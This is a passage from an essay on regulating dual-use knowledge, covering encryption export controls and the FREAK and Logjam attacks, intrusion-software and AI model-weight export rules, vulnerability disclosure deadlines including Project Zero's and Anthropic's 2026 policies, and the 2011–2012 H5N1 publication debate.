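The strongest argument for the controls is that they changed what ordinary people used. A determined foreign government could write its own cipher or download one, but most users kept whatever came with their software, and in the 1990s that often meant 40-bit keys. Many intelligence targets take no special precautions. The National Research Council committee accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption and wanted to keep some of them to give agencies time to adapt. Outsiders cannot judge how much useful intelligence the controls produced because the evidence is secret.

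Some of the harm from export controls appeared 15 years after the government relaxed them. The designers of web encryption had built deliberately weak options into the protocol, including 512-bit RSA keys, so that secure American websites would work with export browsers. (RSA keys need to be much longer than those of ordinary ciphers, because factoring a number is far easier than trying every possible key of the same length.) These options were no longer needed after 2000, but many operators never turned them off.

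*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche et al., 2015) described an attack that became known as FREAK. An attacker on the network between a user and a website altered the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The server sent one, and because of a bug, many browsers accepted it even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then factor the key in hours, for about $100 in rented computing time, and read the traffic. Many servers used the same weak key for days or longer, so factoring it once could expose many visitors. When the researchers announced the attack, internet scans showed that 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates would still supply such a key.

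Two months later Adrian and colleagues published the Logjam attack in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). It exploited a flaw in the protocol itself to force connections down to export-grade Diffie–Hellman, a way of agreeing on a key that relies on arithmetic with a large prime number. Of the million most popular web domains, 8.4% were vulnerable, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same public prime. After a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in about a minute.

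By 2015 these weak options exposed Americans as well as foreigners. The officials who set the limits in the 1990s mainly weighed the intelligence they would lose against the sales companies would lose. They had less reason to think about the risk to users after the limits ended, which depended on how long thousands of server operators took to remove old settings.

### The controls on intrusion software

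Governments continued to apply export law to technical knowledge. In 2012 the Netherlands required a virologist to obtain a licence before sending a paper to a journal. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list of controlled items. Britain and France wanted to control the trade in spyware, which European companies had sold to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

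The group defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring or defeats a device's protections, and then takes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver and command intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. Security researchers saw a problem with controlling the technical knowledge. An exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw, could fit the definition, so a researcher might need a licence to explain to a foreign company how an attacker could exploit a flaw in its product. Coordinated disclosure depends on having such conversations quickly.

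The United States proposed its version in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because Japan's version was difficult to comply with. The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and the American government went back to the other countries to renegotiate, with security researchers advising its delegation. In December 2017 the group exempted technical information exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyberattack. The United States adopted the controls, with these and some other exemptions, in rules that took effect in March 2022.

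The researchers won more quickly than the cryptographers had, probably because they asked for less. Few of them wanted to protect the spyware trade, so governments could meet the researchers' main objection and still keep the control. Italy had shown in 2016 that the control could have some effect, when it withdrew the general export licence of the spyware company Hacking Team.

### Model weights

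In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration applied export law to AI models. *The Parting Blow*, by lawyers at ArentFox Schiff, called these the first export controls of their kind. The controls covered a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The rule applied to certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that now handles encryption licences. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training.

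Published weights were exempt. A developer might therefore need a licence to send a model privately to one data centre abroad, but not to post the same model online for anyone to download. The bureau reasoned that open models were less capable than the best closed ones and that their benefits currently outweighed the risks. The rule was mainly meant to keep private weights from reaching adversaries, so the exemption did not defeat its purpose as long as leading companies had commercial reasons not to publish. But it let developers decide whether to publish. The 1990s exemption for printed code was much narrower, because someone still had to scan the pages and correct the errors.

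Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, 2025), but shortly before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 in a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster confirmed in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the new rule also deleted the export classification for model weights.

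A future attempt to license weights would revive the constitutional question that the encryption cases left open. The Ninth Circuit protected source code because people write it for other people to read. Nobody can read billions of numerical weights that way, so they are more like object code, which the court declined to consider. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Judging by the faults the Ninth Circuit found in the encryption rules, those protections would include specific criteria, firm deadlines and a right to go to court.

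Licensing could at most delay publication, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. The November rule concentrates on computing power. It requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, even if the chips are elsewhere. It also requires a licence for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Chips are much easier to control than code or weights, because only a few companies can make the best ones and nobody can copy them over the internet. But controlling chips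 does not stop anyone from downloading a published model and running it on hardware they already own.

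## Disclosure of software vulnerabilities, from mailing lists to 30-day deadlines

In 2017, security researchers won an exemption from the Wassenaar export controls to protect coordinated disclosure, a practice their own field had taken years to accept. They had never faced a single opponent as powerful as the NSA. Anyone who found a flaw could publish it, but usually only the vendor (the company or volunteer project behind the software) could fix it. Finders and vendors mostly argued about how long the finder should wait before publishing.

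### Full disclosure and its opponents

In November 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department responded by funding a coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone who found a flaw could report it privately to CERT/CC, which told the vendor, waited for a fix and then published a short warning with few technical details. Many researchers thought this gave vendors no reason to hurry. Vendors lost nothing while a flaw stayed secret, and fixing it took programmers away from features that customers would pay for. Some flaws went unfixed for years.

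In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people practiced full disclosure, posting flaws in detail, often with a working exploit and without waiting for a fix. Supporters argued that attackers already traded flaws among themselves, so publication mainly informed everyone else. It let administrators switch off a vulnerable program or test their own machines, and it embarrassed vendors into acting. Some vendors dismissed a flaw until somebody posted code that exploited it. The website of the hacker group L0pht quoted Microsoft calling one vulnerability "completely theoretical" and added the group's slogan, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992".

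Around 2000 a loose movement of hackers called "antisec" argued against publishing software flaws at all. They said that posted exploits armed unskilled attackers, and that security companies publicised flaws to frighten people into buying their products. Many also had a selfish reason, since hackers can keep using an unreported flaw to break into computers. In July 2009 hackers using the antisec name broke into the image-hosting site ImageShack and replaced users' pictures with a manifesto against full disclosure. The movement won few supporters among people who had to defend networks, because the next person to find an unreported flaw can still exploit it.

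Microsoft made a more moderate complaint. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp (2001), who managed the company's Security Response Center, blamed full disclosure for helping the people who wrote five computer worms, including Code Red and Nimda, which had caused billions of dollars of damage in a year. He pointed out that step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaws had been published for every worm, and that some worms reused the published code and even its file names. He argued that administrators didn't need to know how to exploit a flaw in order to patch it, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache in order to take an aspirin. He wanted people who found flaws to keep announcing which products were affected and how to protect them.

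The trade magazine eWeek's editorial *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes, and noted that the company had a response centre but no "prevention center". Culp's example of the copied code is good evidence that publication made the worms easier to write. But he acknowledged that vendors had released patches before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and that few customers had installed them. A skilled attacker could have worked out the flaws by studying those patches. The unpatched machines also weakened the case for full disclosure, because its supporters had said that published exploits would push administrators into updating.

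### From report to publication

Coordinated disclosure begins when the finder privately reports a flaw to the vendor, with enough detail to reproduce it. The vendor confirms the flaw and judges its severity. The finder or the vendor reserves a CVE number, a standard identifier for the flaw in a public catalogue. While the details are under embargo, the vendor writes and tests a fix, and may warn other companies that use the same code. It then releases the fix, which protects users only once they install it, along with an advisory that credits the finder. The finder publishes the technical details at the same time or somewhat later.

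If the vendor does not answer, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to try contacting it. The security company Rapid7 (2022) tells CERT/CC about a flaw after 15 days and publishes after 60. If a vendor answers but refuses to fix the problem, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, publishes the report with its own assessment of the refusal. Project Zero (2019) argues that there is no reason to keep something secret if the vendor does not consider it a security problem, and it credits this rule with making vendors examine reports more carefully.

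Shared code makes the process slower. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap", in which the original developer has a fix but the companies that build products on that code have not yet shipped it. Project Zero therefore began announcing, within a week of each report, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire, while keeping the technical details private.

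### Deadlines as a compromise

A hacker known as rain forest puppy wrote the first widely used disclosure rules for people who find vulnerabilities. He posted the announcement, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (2000), to the Bugtraq mailing list that June. He wrote the rules because vendors kept complaining that nobody had given them a chance to respond, or that a finder had broken an "unwritten" standard of notice.

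Rain forest puppy published *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* in 2000, after more than 400 suggestions. A vendor had five working days to reply and then had to report its progress at least every five working days. As long as it did so, the finder was expected to allow reasonable time for a fix. The policy set no limit on the total wait, so a vendor that kept reporting progress could take months. It asked vendors to credit finders and strongly discouraged payment, which could look like extortion.

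In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of normally publishing a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. In 2002, Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal submitted a draft standard for disclosure to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical specifications, but its members thought the subject was outside their remit. A group of companies that included Microsoft suggested 30 days as a starting point in 2003, but most large vendors still thought the vendor should choose the date.

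Google's researchers had worked that way for over a decade, and Project Zero recalled that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. When Google set up the team in 2014, it gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before the team published it. Microsoft objected the following January, after Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before the company's scheduled monthly update. Google (2015) soon changed the policy in response to outside criticism, agreeing to delay publication if a vendor promised a fix within 14 days after the deadline.

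Another complaint was that attackers could use the technical details before most users had installed the patch. In 2020 Project Zero tried publishing on day 90 even if the vendor had fixed the flaw earlier, hoping vendors would patch sooner to give users more time. Willis (2021) reported no significant change in how fast vendors developed patches. Project Zero then adopted the "90+30" policy, which gave vendors 90 days to write a fix and users 30 more to install it before the details appeared. Willis expected to shorten this to 84+28 in 2022 and cut it further later, but the 90+30 rule stayed in place until November 2026.

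Project Zero granted very few exceptions. The best-known exception concerned Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of most modern processors, which it reported in June 2017. Chip makers and operating-system developers had to develop fixes together, and Project Zero let the embargo run for 216 days. The embargo ended six days before the agreed date, after outsiders had noticed unexplained changes to the public source code of Linux and guessed the reason.

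### Evidence that deadlines speed up patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues, 2010) measured how public disclosure affects the speed at which vendors release patches. It used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to compare flaws that were already public with flaws that were still private. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was about two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. For example, if a vendor has a 1% chance each day of finishing a patch, half of its patches take longer than about 69 days. Raising the daily chance to 2.5% cuts that to about 27 days.

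The published flaws were not chosen at random, so they may have been easier to fix or more alarming than the others, although Arora and colleagues accounted for severity and several other differences. They also measured the effect of publicity, whereas a deadline relies on the threat of it. The threat should still work if vendors hurry to deal with publicity.

Vendors usually meet Project Zero's deadline, according to its own records. By February 2015 they had fixed 154 of its bugs, 85% of them within 90 days. For bugs both reported and fixed after 1 October 2014 the share was 95%, but that figure is biased in the policy's favour, because bugs from that period that would take six months to fix could not yet be counted. The long-run record is more convincing. By July 2025 Project Zero had set 90-day deadlines for 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published only 95 of them without a patch.

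Schoen (2022) analysed 376 reports that Project Zero made between 2019 and 2021. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days for bugs reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. The largest drop came in 2020, the year of the trial that Willis had judged to have had little effect. Microsoft's average rose from 85 days to 87 that year, while Google's fell from 49 to 22. Schoen warned that the samples were small and that researchers might have chosen different targets. Vendors may also treat Project Zero's reports better than other people's, since they know the team will publish. And there is no comparison group of similar flaws that Project Zero reported without a deadline.

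Schoen's figures for web browsers also show how long each stage of a fix took. Developers of WebKit, the code behind Apple's Safari, took 11.6 days on average to put a fix into their public source code and another 61.1 to release it to users. Chrome took 5.3 and 24.6 days. During the second stage, an attacker could read the fix and work out the flaw while users were still exposed.

Measurements of attacks support both sides of the dispute over whether to publish vulnerabilities. Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched security data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. Those attacks lasted 312 days on average, so keeping the flaws undisclosed had not protected the victims. But after disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. A few skilled intruders had been using the flaws selectively,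 and publication let many others use them too.

### Lawsuits, safe harbours and bounties

Vendors sometimes responded with legal threats to people who found flaws. In 2000 the music industry invited the public to break the watermarks it planned to use to prevent copying. Edward Felten of Princeton University and his colleagues broke most of them, gave up the prize money so that they could publish, and prepared a conference paper. In April 2001 an industry lawyer warned them that presenting it could violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans tools for getting around copy protection. They withdrew the paper and sued for the right to publish it. The industry then said it had never intended to sue, and the researchers presented the work that August. A judge dismissed their case in November, so it produced no ruling that would protect other researchers.

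In August 2008 three MIT students planned a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON on weaknesses in the Boston subway's fare cards. The transit authority persuaded a federal judge to block the talk for ten days. The order did little to keep the information secret, because the organisers had already handed out the slides on CDs and the authority had attached the students' confidential report to a public court filing. A second judge refused to extend the order because he did not think the federal computer-crime law applied to giving a talk.

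The manufacturer NXP had lost a similar case the month before, when a Dutch court refused to stop Radboud University in Nijmegen from publishing flaws in a widely used smart card. In 2013, however, Volkswagen obtained an injunction from the English High Court to stop Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues from Nijmegen from publishing how they had broken Megamos Crypto, a chip that stops thieves from starting many makes of car. The researchers had told the chip's manufacturer nine months before their planned publication, longer than any deadline then in common use. Volkswagen won partly because the judge thought the secret algorithm had probably reached the researchers through somebody else's breach of confidence. Volkswagen would have accepted a redacted paper, but the researchers refused. They published in 2015 after agreeing to remove one sentence.

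American officials later reduced the legal risk. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress exempted good-faith security research on many devices from the copyright law's ban, and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for such research under the computer-crime law. Neither change binds a foreign court, and private companies can still sue.

Bug bounties gave people who found flaws a financial reason to cooperate with vendors. Netscape paid for reports in 1995, but the practice spread slowly. Google began paying for flaws in its websites and browser in 2010, and Microsoft, after years of refusing, followed in 2013. Under a typical programme, the vendor promises not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and pays them only if they keep quiet until it agrees to publication. A slow vendor can therefore use a bounty to delay disclosure. Vendors also struggle to match what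 other buyers pay for the most valuable flaws. In 2019 Zerodium, a broker whose government customers needed flaws to stay unfixed, offered up to $2.5 million for a complete attack on an Android phone.

### Rediscovery and the length of an embargo

While a flaw is under embargo, someone else may find it. Willis (2020) wrote that Project Zero regularly came across "bug collisions", in which an attacker had already found and used the flaw it was reporting. In 2017, two groups published very different estimates of how often this happens.

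*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied a private collection of about 200 exploits for flaws that had been secret when their owners acquired them. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, looked at more than 4,000 reported vulnerabilities in browsers, Android phones and a widely used encryption library, and estimated that two or more people independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

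The two groups counted different things. RAND studied flaws held by people who wanted to keep using them and had presumably chosen ones that were hard to find. Its count did not include outsiders who rediscovered the flaws but kept quiet. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports of flaws in popular products that many researchers were searching at once.

A yearly rate can be converted into the risk during an embargo. Let *r* be the chance that someone else finds the flaw within a year and *t* the length of the embargo in days. If the risk is the same every day, the chance of rediscovery during the embargo is

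1 − (1 − *r*)^(*t*/365).

At RAND's yearly rediscovery rate of 5.7%, a flaw has about a 1.4% chance of being rediscovered within 90 days. At a yearly rate of 20%, the chance is about 5%. Cutting the embargo to 30 days lowers those chances to about 0.5% and 2%, a small gain for giving the vendor two months less to fix the flaw. If AI tools raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 90%, the same cut would lower the chance of rediscovery during the embargo from about 43% to 17%.

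The formula probably understates the early risk. In Herr and colleagues' Android data, about 20% of flaws had a second finder within 90 days, but only slightly more did within 120. Rediscoveries seem to cluster, perhaps because researchers take up a new tool or a popular target at the same time. They may cluster even more when many people run similar AI models on the same code.

The risk of rediscovery alone does not justify publishing an unfixed flaw. If nobody else has found it by day 30, the chance that someone will in the next 60 days is about 32% at the 90% annual rediscovery rate, whereas publication reveals it to every attacker immediately. Some of the people who rediscover it would be researchers who report it and do no harm. A short deadline helps mainly if it makes vendors fix flaws sooner or lets users protect themselves without a patch.

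### The policies of November 2026

Two of the best-known finders of vulnerabilities shortened their deadlines within three days of each other. Natalie Silvanovich announced Project Zero's new policy on 13 November 2026 in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026). AI had made it more likely that several people would find the same flaw. Her team was finding several vulnerabilities a week in products where it had once found a few a year, so it could no longer negotiate over each one. It will now publish on a set day whether or not the vendor has patched the flaw, much as it did in the 2020 trial.

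Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on 16 November. Its announcement, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), also cited a rising rate of rediscovery but gave no figure. The table compares Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
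|---|---|---|
| Deadline in late 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
| Later deadlines | 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others |
| If the vendor fixes the flaw early | Details still appear on the deadline | Full details normally appear 30 days after the patch |
| Extra time | Only in rare cases, to prevent harm on a very large scale | 14 days for a vendor making progress; negotiable for very difficult fixes |
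| Flaws already under attack | 7 days | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
| Role of severity | None | Sets the deadline; Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's rating |

Silvanovich rejects severity as a criterion because it affects how much damage a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. Her argument can be extended, because a severe flaw does more damage both if an attacker finds it during the embargo and if the finder publishes it before a fix exists. Severity alone therefore does not show which disclosure date is better. Anthropic's rule makes more sense as a way to direct scarce labour, because it encourages vendors to fix the dangerous flaws first. It also gives maintainers a reason to underrate flaws, since a moderate rating can gain them 15 days.

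They also disagree about whether to withhold details after a patch is released. Silvanovich thinks doing so gives users a false sense of secrecy, because AI lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost at once. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports a similar argument from the security researcher Himanshu Anand. Anthropic shortened its delay from 45 days to 30 but still waits, so that users have time to install the patch. The delay can be longer under Project Zero's current policy, which sets a fixed date for disclosure. If a vendor fixes a flaw on day 20, the details stay private for another 70 days.

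The vendors Project Zero consulted worried most that a sudden change would expose flaws while they were still improving their processes. They also feared that teams would neglect more serious bugs to fix the ones with deadlines, or would stop trying if a deadline was impossible. Silvanovich's answer was to shorten the deadline in steps, hoping vendors would learn to fix every bug quickly. That should help large companies that can pay for faster testing, but how it helps a volunteer is less clear.

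Faster attacks also weaken an argument Project Zero made for years, that publishing an occasional unfixed flaw hardly helps attackers because turning a report into a reliable attack takes skill and a lot of work. If AI now does much of that work, a missed deadline is more dangerous than before. Silvanovich accepts that delay still has some short-term benefit, and encourages vendors to prepare other defences, such as temporarily switching off the vulnerable part of a program.

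Many maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle. DZone describes a conflict between Google's Project Zero and FFmpeg, a mostly volunteer project whose video software is in a huge number of products. FFmpeg's developers argued that a company as rich as Google should send patches or money with its reports. The Atlantic Council reports that the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said security reports had doubled in a year. Curl had stopped paying bounties in January 2026 because the money attracted worthless AI-written reports.

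The quality of AI reports has since improved, but fixes have not kept up. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with models such as Claude Mythos Preview. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the vulnerability-tracking company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings from the project, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. That ratio makes vendors look worse than they are, because many of the findings had not been checked. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that its staff had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a more useful count of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects, of which maintainers had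 definitely patched 629, or about 12%.

Anthropic promises to include a suggested patch where it can and to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large batch of reports. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) notes that some serious flaws had passed the old 90-day deadline without publication, and that Anthropic gave their maintainers 30 more days. Extensions protect users when a project is trying to fix a flaw, but a deadline that the finder often waives puts little pressure on anyone. Project Zero has made five exceptions in 12 years, which is probably one reason vendors take its deadlines seriously.

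Some maintainers would prefer no embargo at all. In an April 2026 discussion called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for large open-source projects, was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw discovered with a language model, which would make keeping it secret a waste of effort. Alan Coopersmith added in May that maintainers of the Linux kernel and several internet name servers seemed to agree. Lucas Holt objected that dropping embargoes could hurt small projects. Even if an AI model could find a flaw in one, he argued, people may not be looking for it, and a maintainer who fixes it with AI still needs a few days to test the new version. Stanley accepted this and said he had been thinking of popular software.

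The cost of finding a flaw probably matters as well. If a free model can find it on a laptop, other people may already know about it, whereas a flaw that took tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find may stay private for longer. Neither of the new policies bases its deadline on that cost or on how many people are likely to be searching the same code.

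## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

A vendor can usually fix a software flaw within a few months, so the person who found it can agree to wait before publishing. Virologists who learn how a virus could become more dangerous have no equivalent party to notify. Better surveillance and vaccines can take years to develop, and the laboratories working on them may need the same details that an attacker would want.

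Biologists had one famous success in governing their own research. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease. Researchers observed the halt, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end it. They agreed to resume most of the work under containment that matched the estimated risk, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the risks began to seem smaller.

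The Asilomar agreement set out how to do experiments safely. It gave little guidance on results that someone might misuse, because the organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda and scientists remained free to publish. In 2001, Australian researchers published such a result after debating whether to do so. They had altered the mousepox virus while trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice, and were surprised to find that it killed mice that should have been resistant, including some vaccinated ones. Critics feared that the paper would suggest ways to make smallpox deadlier.

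After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American government looked for a way to catch such cases earlier. A National Research Council committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved special scrutiny, and in 2004 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to advise it on dual-use research. The board's first case was the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) reports that government scientists had done the work and that the board quickly supported publication in 2005, without much public debate. It was still unknown what would happen if the board objected to a paper.

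### What the two groups found

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that has infected people since 1997. By 2012 about 60% of those known to have caught it had died, though doctors may have missed mild cases. Nearly all the known patients had caught it from birds, and scientists did not know whether the virus could adapt to spread easily among mammals.

Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo led two NIH-funded groups that modified H5N1 bird flu. Each group found that relatively few genetic changes allowed the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to influenza somewhat as humans do. The experiments did not show that the modified viruses would spread between people, or how likely the same changes were in nature. Kawaoka's group used less virulent strains than Fouchier's, a difference that later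 split the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

Both projects were gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. Van der Bruggen (2015) points out in *Gain-of-Function Debate* that such experiments are routine in biology. The argument was about the few that make a dangerous virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species.

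Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) quotes a report of the talk in which he said his team had "mutated the hell out of H5N1" and then done "something really, really stupid". The talk caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials on both sides of the Atlantic.

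Fouchier had not broken any rules, and he had served on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Dutch and American authorities had approved his laboratory's safety measures. But the Dutch safety assessment did not cover whether the research was desirable or whether its results should be published, as the health minister told parliament in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), the Dutch government's series of letters on the affair. The first serious discussion of misuse therefore began when the papers were nearly ready to print.

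### From redaction to publication

Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), describes the board's review in *H5N1*. White House security staff saw the two manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which asked the NSABB for advice. On 20 December 2011 the board announced its recommendation that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

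The members had agreed unanimously, and they explained their reasons in *Science* in January. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints that article with the other official statements. The members feared that somebody could use the details to start a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918, and they compared the moment to Asilomar. Their advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers back and the researchers accepted redaction under protest. NIH promised a secure way to give the missing details to people who needed them for public health.

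On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers, about 40 in all, announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, and on any work with the viruses that already did. Other H5N1 research continued. By pausing the experiments rather than the publication of results, which the NSABB had discussed, the researchers gave governments time to talk without conceding that the finished papers should stay secret.

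The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They read the full and redacted manuscripts under tight security and agreed that redaction was "not viable". From a public health perspective they preferred full publication, but only after a review of the safety and security questions and an effort to explain the research to the public. They also wanted the moratorium extended. The choice of participants probably influenced the outcome, since most were experts on influenza or public health. Dutch ministers complained in March that nobody present specialised in security or the spread of weapons.

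The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. Its members also saw unpublished data on the virus in the wild and heard a classified security briefing. This time they voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the majority no longer thought the papers would help anyone do harm in the near term. The genetic changes did not appear to produce a virus that both spread through the air between ferrets and caused severe disease. The six dissenters read Fouchier's manuscript differently and thought his modified viruses looked as dangerous as the original strain. In April the Dutch government was still telling parliament much the same. The research groups had designed their experiments to show that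 airborne spread was possible, not to measure how severe the disease was. More experiments might have resolved the disagreement, but the moratorium had stopped that kind of work.

The health secretary and NIH's director accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, once he had a Dutch export licence.

The 60-day moratorium lasted a year. American agencies had also promised to observe it, so laboratories that depended on their grants had little to gain by breaking it. In June 2012 Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded the work, said that officials were "still struggling with the criteria" for future experiments, as MDedge reported. The researchers declared the moratorium over in January 2013, but only for countries that had settled their safety conditions. Laboratories in the United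 States or with American money had to wait for new funding rules. In October 2014, after accidents with other microbes in federal laboratories, the White House suspended new funding for some of this research.

### Why redaction failed

Under the NSABB's December plan, journals would remove the details, and somebody would then pass them to the scientists and health officials who needed them, but no system existed for sharing them. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a later essay, explains that no authority was able and willing to decide who should receive the full papers, because one laboratory was in the Netherlands and one of the journals was international. Kenneth Berns, a member of the board, gave Holtcamp a similar explanation in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012).

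The participants in Geneva considered how to share the redacted details with approved applicants only. Somebody would have to set the criteria for access, check applicants in many countries, send them the details securely and stop them from passing the details on. Governments would also have to agree on who was liable if something went wrong. The participants saw no way to arrange this soon enough for laboratories watching for dangerous strains. They added that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed. This objection was weaker because redaction could still have slowed people with less expertise.

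American law made a compromise harder. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government either classified fundamental research or left scientists free to publish it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that classification was impractical for work that people without security clearances had already done in open laboratories. Redaction was possible only through export controls. Published research is generally exempt from those controls, but details that a journal left out would not be. As *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* notes, the law could then have stopped researchers from sharing those details with the WHO's partners abroad, who were among the people the NSABB wanted to have them.

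Withholding the results also threatened an agreement on sharing viruses. Indonesia had stopped sending H5N1 samples to the WHO's network in 2007, complaining that companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford. In May 2011, after years of negotiation, the WHO's members agreed that countries would share their flu viruses and receive some of the benefits. Fouchier and Kawaoka had used material from Indonesia and Vietnam that they received before the agreement, but countries with H5N1 outbreaks could still reasonably ask why they should keep sending viruses to foreign laboratories if the United States withheld what those laboratories learned. The WHO warned in December 2011 that the research must not undermine the agreement, and in March 2012 the NSABB's majority cited the danger to international cooperation as a reason to publish.

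Both the majority and the six dissenters still thought a system for controlled access was urgently needed. They expected that there would soon be other results that only some people should see. NIH said it was still working on the idea, but it had concluded that nobody could build such a system quickly, if at all.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye criticise the NSABB for a different reason. They think it overestimated how much anyone could do with a published paper. Methods sections are short and leave out most of what went wrong, and much laboratory skill comes only with practice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye interviewed a scientist at the J. Craig Venter Institute who had worked beside an expert colleague on a harmless step in transplanting a bacterial genome. Both used the same materials and, as far as the scientist could tell, the same technique, but the expert got 2,000 successful colonies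 and the scientist got 20. In the flu case, the NSABB had questioned the lead authors but not the people who did the laboratory work.

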